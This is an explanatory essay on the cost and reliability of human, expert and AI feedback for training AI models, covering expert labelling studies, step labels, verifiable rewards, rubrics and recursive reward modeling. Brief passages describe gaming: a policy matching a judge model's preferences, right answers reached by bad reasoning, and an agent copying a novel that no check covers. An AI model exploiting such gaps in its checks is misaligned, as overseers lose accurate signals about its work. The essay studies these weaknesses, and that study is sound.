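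AI judges' errors on matters of taste are harder to fix with more reasoning or a search. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models they had used for annotation, including some with web search, into a single judge. It scored 89.6% on pairs with a verifiable answer but only 75.7% at predicting which of two replies chatbot users preferred. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on pairs selected with the help of human labels, predicted users' preferences slightly better, scoring 77.3%.

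## What does feedback cost when the task is hard to judge?

AI judges are least reliable on matters of taste and on questions that need facts they never learned, so developers still need people for many of these labels. Qualified people can take far longer over each label than contractors took to compare two game clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 comparisons at about five hours of work and $36. If a specialist needs two hours to judge one piece of work, 1,000 judgments take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour.

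### Two hours to review a day's work

The two hours are an assumption, but Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *GDPval*, a set of test tasks that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, into tasks for AI models. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one, both unlabeled.

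Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes, presumably because they had to read the request and its files first. That review cost $86 at the median wage for each occupation, though the researchers think people this experienced cost more. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361.

To compare one model with the professionals, OpenAI collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, these would take about 2,000 hours, though experts sometimes ranked several versions together, which may have saved time.

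Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If they erred independently, each was wrong about 18% of the time, and each comparison provided at most 0.33 bits of information. In 2017, an hour of comparing game clips produced about 1,000 labels, or up to 700 bits. The expert comparisons, at about one an hour, provided about 1/2,000 as much information per hour.

Longer tasks will probably raise the cost of feedback further, because there is more to review. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. The 2025 models' win rate against people was highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

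### The price of an expert's time

Other projects have paid much less per judgment. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks, such as explaining to a client what it may do between signing a deal and closing it. Lawyers from two large American firms worked for free, and the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour. They valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. For *KoBLEX* (2025), legal experts in South Korea revised and evaluated questions and answers about the law. For *LexPilot* (2026), two experts with master's degrees in law checked whether 800 requests for legal advice in China were complete.

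| Project | What an expert judged | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | A model's version of a professional task | 109 minutes | $86 |
| Yang and colleagues | Which of two legal documents is better | 1.9 minutes | $4 or $32 |
| *KoBLEX* | A legal question and its answer | 1.9 minutes | $0.94 |
| *LexPilot* | Whether a request for advice is complete | 1.1 minutes | $0.28 |

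The first item costs about 300 times as much as the last because the pay rate is three times as high and the work takes nearly 100 times as long. An expert label can therefore be cheap if the question is narrow or the expert reads quickly. The ten licensed physicians who judged answers for *ProMedical* (2026), for example, earned $4 per answer.

The lawyers spent two minutes on a comparison, which is also a reason to doubt their judgments, since carefully checking two legal documents should take longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have relied partly on shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. A lawyer's choice matched what most of the others chose for the same task and levels of quality 66% of the time.

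Scheduling is a constraint as well as money. According to Lambert, buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and can't always postpone the work if they turn out to need the labels later.

### Marking every step of a solution

An expert who reads a long answer could report more than whether it is good. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested this at OpenAI on difficult mathematics problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions one line at a time, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step for most of the data. The reward model trained on about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

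They wanted finer labels because a label that shows only that a solution is wrong leaves the reward model to work out which step caused the failure. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so the label "wrong" adds little information.

Suppose 90% of solutions to a problem are wrong and the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps. Labeling a whole solution right or wrong then provides at most 0.47 bits of information. Marking the first wrong step provides up to 3.5 bits, about seven times as much. When there is no answer key, marking the step takes little extra human time, because a person already has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong.

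Lightman and colleagues compared this reward model with one trained only on whether each final answer was correct. Each model picked the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the other model, which had trained on about ten times as many solutions. An earlier study of school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues had found the two kinds of label about equally good. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to scale, since their results suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many whole-solution labels, and that step labels work better than whole-solution labels as their number grows.

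The researchers also chose which solutions people would see. They used software to check the final answers and find solutions that were wrong but that the current reward model rated highly. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The researchers collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model after each round.

In a separate experiment, "Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated that choosing convincing but wrong solutions to label produced the same accuracy from 2.6 times fewer labels. The labels in that experiment came from the paper's largest reward model, because repeating the collection with people would have cost too much. Retraining the model that chose the solutions didn't help there, and it made training unstable. The method also depends on an answer key, so a developer who collects labels on legal advice has no automatic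 way to find the memos that are convincing but wrong.

The researchers don't say how many hours the 800,000 labels took, but at a hypothetical 20 seconds per step, the total would be about 4,400 hours. Labellers first had to match the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers later removed people whose quality fell too far. Including quality checks and unfinished tasks, they collected about 1.09 million labels.

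Later projects used software to label steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one line of work that generates the labels automatically and a newer one that uses formal verification tools, which check each step against strict logical rules. One common method is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it succeeds. If success becomes much less likely after a step, the step was probably bad.

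*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this method to programs that write software tests. The researchers inspected 450 of the automatic labels and corrected 46, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search documents before answering. Its researchers agreed with an AI labeller on 84% of steps in 50 attempts. In a second audit, by a more advanced AI model, agreement was 0.82 on final answers but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For reasoning steps, the labeller has to decide whether a thought added useful information. Step labels are thus easiest to automate where the result can be checked, and least reliable on the intermediate reasoning they are supposed to improve.

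### Rewards without labels

If software can check an answer, a developer may not need a reward model. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Researchers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Software can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as Lambert's example of a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g.

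People still have to write or find the answers or tests, but only once per task, whereas a label covers one response or one pair of responses. One test can score a million attempts at the same program without any more human work.

These checks miss bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues noticed such cases in their mathematics data. They used a reward model that judged the steps to label whole solutions as right or wrong, and these labels produced better models than labels from checking final answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes recent methods that combine automatic checks with written criteria to penalise such reasoning.

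Pass-or-fail rewards also teach little when every attempt fails. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work this out for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and compares every response with the group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{response's reward} - \text{group's average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

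The policy learns nothing from a prompt if its responses all fail or all succeed, because they then have the same reward. With eight responses and a success rate of *p*, the probability of this is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 43% when the policy succeeds one time in ten and 92% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. The policy therefore learns least from the hardest tasks. A reward that scored failures by how close they came to succeeding would avoid the problem, but judging that usually takes more than an answer key.

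Many professional tasks have no answer to check, and their results can be a misleading measure of the work's quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts are against the client, while a weak one may win because the law is clearly on its side. Rewarding wins would therefore partly reward luck.

Some tasks fall between these extremes, and software can check them in part. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) judges a response on separate criteria. For a criterion with a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant detail from the response and a program checks it. An AI judge scores the vaguer criteria.

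### Writing down the criteria

A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. It lets an expert describe a good answer once, and an AI judge can then apply the description to every response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way, with a separate rubric for each prompt. In their simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

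Suppose answers to a medical question are graded on four weighted criteria: naming the right condition (essential, 1.0), explaining when to seek urgent care (important, 0.7), explaining the cause (optional, 0.3) and avoiding a common error (0.9). A response that meets all but the urgent-care criterion earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. In the version that worked best, the judge instead read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

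Gunjal and colleagues tested human-written rubrics using HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. They trained on about 3,500 of them and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the AI judge had during training | Score on the test conversations |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
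| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the AI model had a reference answer to work from. Some of the expert's work had therefore moved into the reference answers. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and scored the main results. This weakens the evidence, because a policy that learned to match that model's preferences would also have scored well.

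In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each took nearly 18 minutes, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while an AI model wrote one for two cents. At the clinicians' speed, rubrics for 3,500 conversations would take about 1,030 hours and cost about $103,000. In the project's later experiments, the AI-written rubrics agreed with clinicians' rankings no less than the human-written ones did. Clinicians had the most trouble turning certain judgments into criteria, including how well a record captured a patient's emotions.

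Legal and professional tasks take longer still. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts in turn worked on the reference answer and criteria for each of 872 tasks, at a cost of $44 to $74 per expert per task. The total was about $154,000 for 12,337 criteria. For *PLawBench* (2026), experts on Chinese law spent an average of three hours on each question and its supporting material. Annotators for *ProfBench* (2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, or 800 to 1,600 hours in all. For each task, they wrote a prompt that called for a report of several pages, set 15 to 60 criteria and graded the responses of three AI models.

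Reusing a rubric lowers its cost per response. A $29.50 rubric that scores 1,000 responses costs about three cents per response, plus computing, while an expert's comparison covers only two responses. But each new prompt needs its own rubric, because Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they applied one general list of criteria to every prompt.

A single rubric may be enough if the task is narrow. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping names and numbers from the original question, and checked the resulting scores against the experts' grades. A frozen AI judge then applied the criteria throughout training, so about 100 expert judgments guided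 rewards for some 632,000 attempts (eight rewrites for each of 79,000 questions).

The trained model found relevant documents up to 6% more often than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. But the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the reward included an automatic check for whether the documents contained those answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a rubric to an answer key than for replacing the key with a rubric.

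### Lawyers who prefer the longer document

Experts can also be wrong about the work they judge. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write each legal document at three levels of quality, set by instructions on things like depth of analysis and precision. Lawyers who compared two documents preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When lawyers instead scored documents against rubrics that other legal experts had written, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each rubric score took 4.7 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison.

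The rubrics did badly partly because about three-quarters of their individual criteria gave the same score to two documents of different quality. Yang and colleagues also suggest that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness, that they find hard to list in advance. Pooling many lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly on most tasks, which means much of the lawyers' disagreement was random and cancelled out.

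The lawyers' preference for length would not cancel out. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions in which the worse document was longer and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applied to every comparison, lawyers would pick the better document only about 56% of the time when length gave no clue.

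The experiment can't fully separate error from legitimate preference. A thorough legal analysis may need to be longer, and nobody independently established that each "excellent" document was better than the "good" one. Experts also disagreed in this way in GDPval. OpenAI took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human version and asked more experts how bad the model's work was. In 23% of the ratings, they said the model's version was better.

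### Help for the person judging

An AI model could help by criticising the work before a person judges it. Checking whether one step contains the mistake a critic describes should be quicker than searching ten steps for it. The person still makes the decision, so a false objection from the critic takes up some of their time but doesn't necessarily produce a wrong label, whereas a mistake by an AI judge working alone would.

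There is some evidence that assistance changes people's answers. In Liu and colleagues' project, people without AI tools disagreed with the tool-assisted labels on about a fifth of the pairs. The project had no independent answers to check against, so the comparison doesn't prove that the assisted answers were right.

Lightman and colleagues' mathematics data could support a stricter test, since people have already marked the first wrong step in tens of thousands of solutions. One group could judge the solutions without help and another with a critic's comments, and researchers could count the mistakes each group finds and the minutes it spends. The test would need to include solutions in which the critic misses the mistake, because people who rely on a critic may stop looking for anything it doesn't mention.

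### Training agents to help judge the next agent

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed extending this kind of help through what they call recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. An agent can help by summarising a large amount of material, finding relevant information or solving a part of the problem that the person has separated out.

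Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. At the reading speed assumed earlier for chat responses, a novel of 100,000 words takes about seven hours, so comparing two takes 14 hours. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge the results.

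Training the assistants also takes human labels, so the method saves time only if people use the assistants often enough. Suppose that training them takes 3,000 hours of human judgment and that they cut each comparison from 14 hours to one. The time saved would match the training time after about 230 comparisons. A developer who needs thousands of comparisons, or who can use the same assistants for other kinds of writing, would save a great deal of time.

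The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a person can check a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once by following the route, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders to search if every town connects to every other. But they note that judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out. If the agent has to explain its answer, they argue, the assumption holds again, because an explanation is usually easier to assess than to write.

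GDPval gives some support for the assumption in office work, where reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and doing the task took 404. Judging was about four times faster than producing, a far smaller gap than in the puzzle about the towns. These figures measure only time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so they may have finished their reviews without finding everything that was wrong.

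Dividing up the judgment also risks leaving something out. If the assistants cover plot, grammar and character but nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing one, the writing agent can copy without being penalized. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the judgment and another look for aspects the proposal misses.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether flaws accumulate along the chain. Suppose that each of five agents adds a flaw to 5% of the evaluations it helps with. If every flaw passes on to the next stage, about a quarter of the evaluations at the fifth stage are flawed. If each stage catches half the flaws it inherits, the share stays just under 10% however long the chain becomes. To keep flaws from accumulating, they suggest using several agents at each stage or training agents to look for flaws. To measure how many flaws a stage catches, a developer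 would need work with known flaws, which is most expensive to obtain for the hardest tasks.
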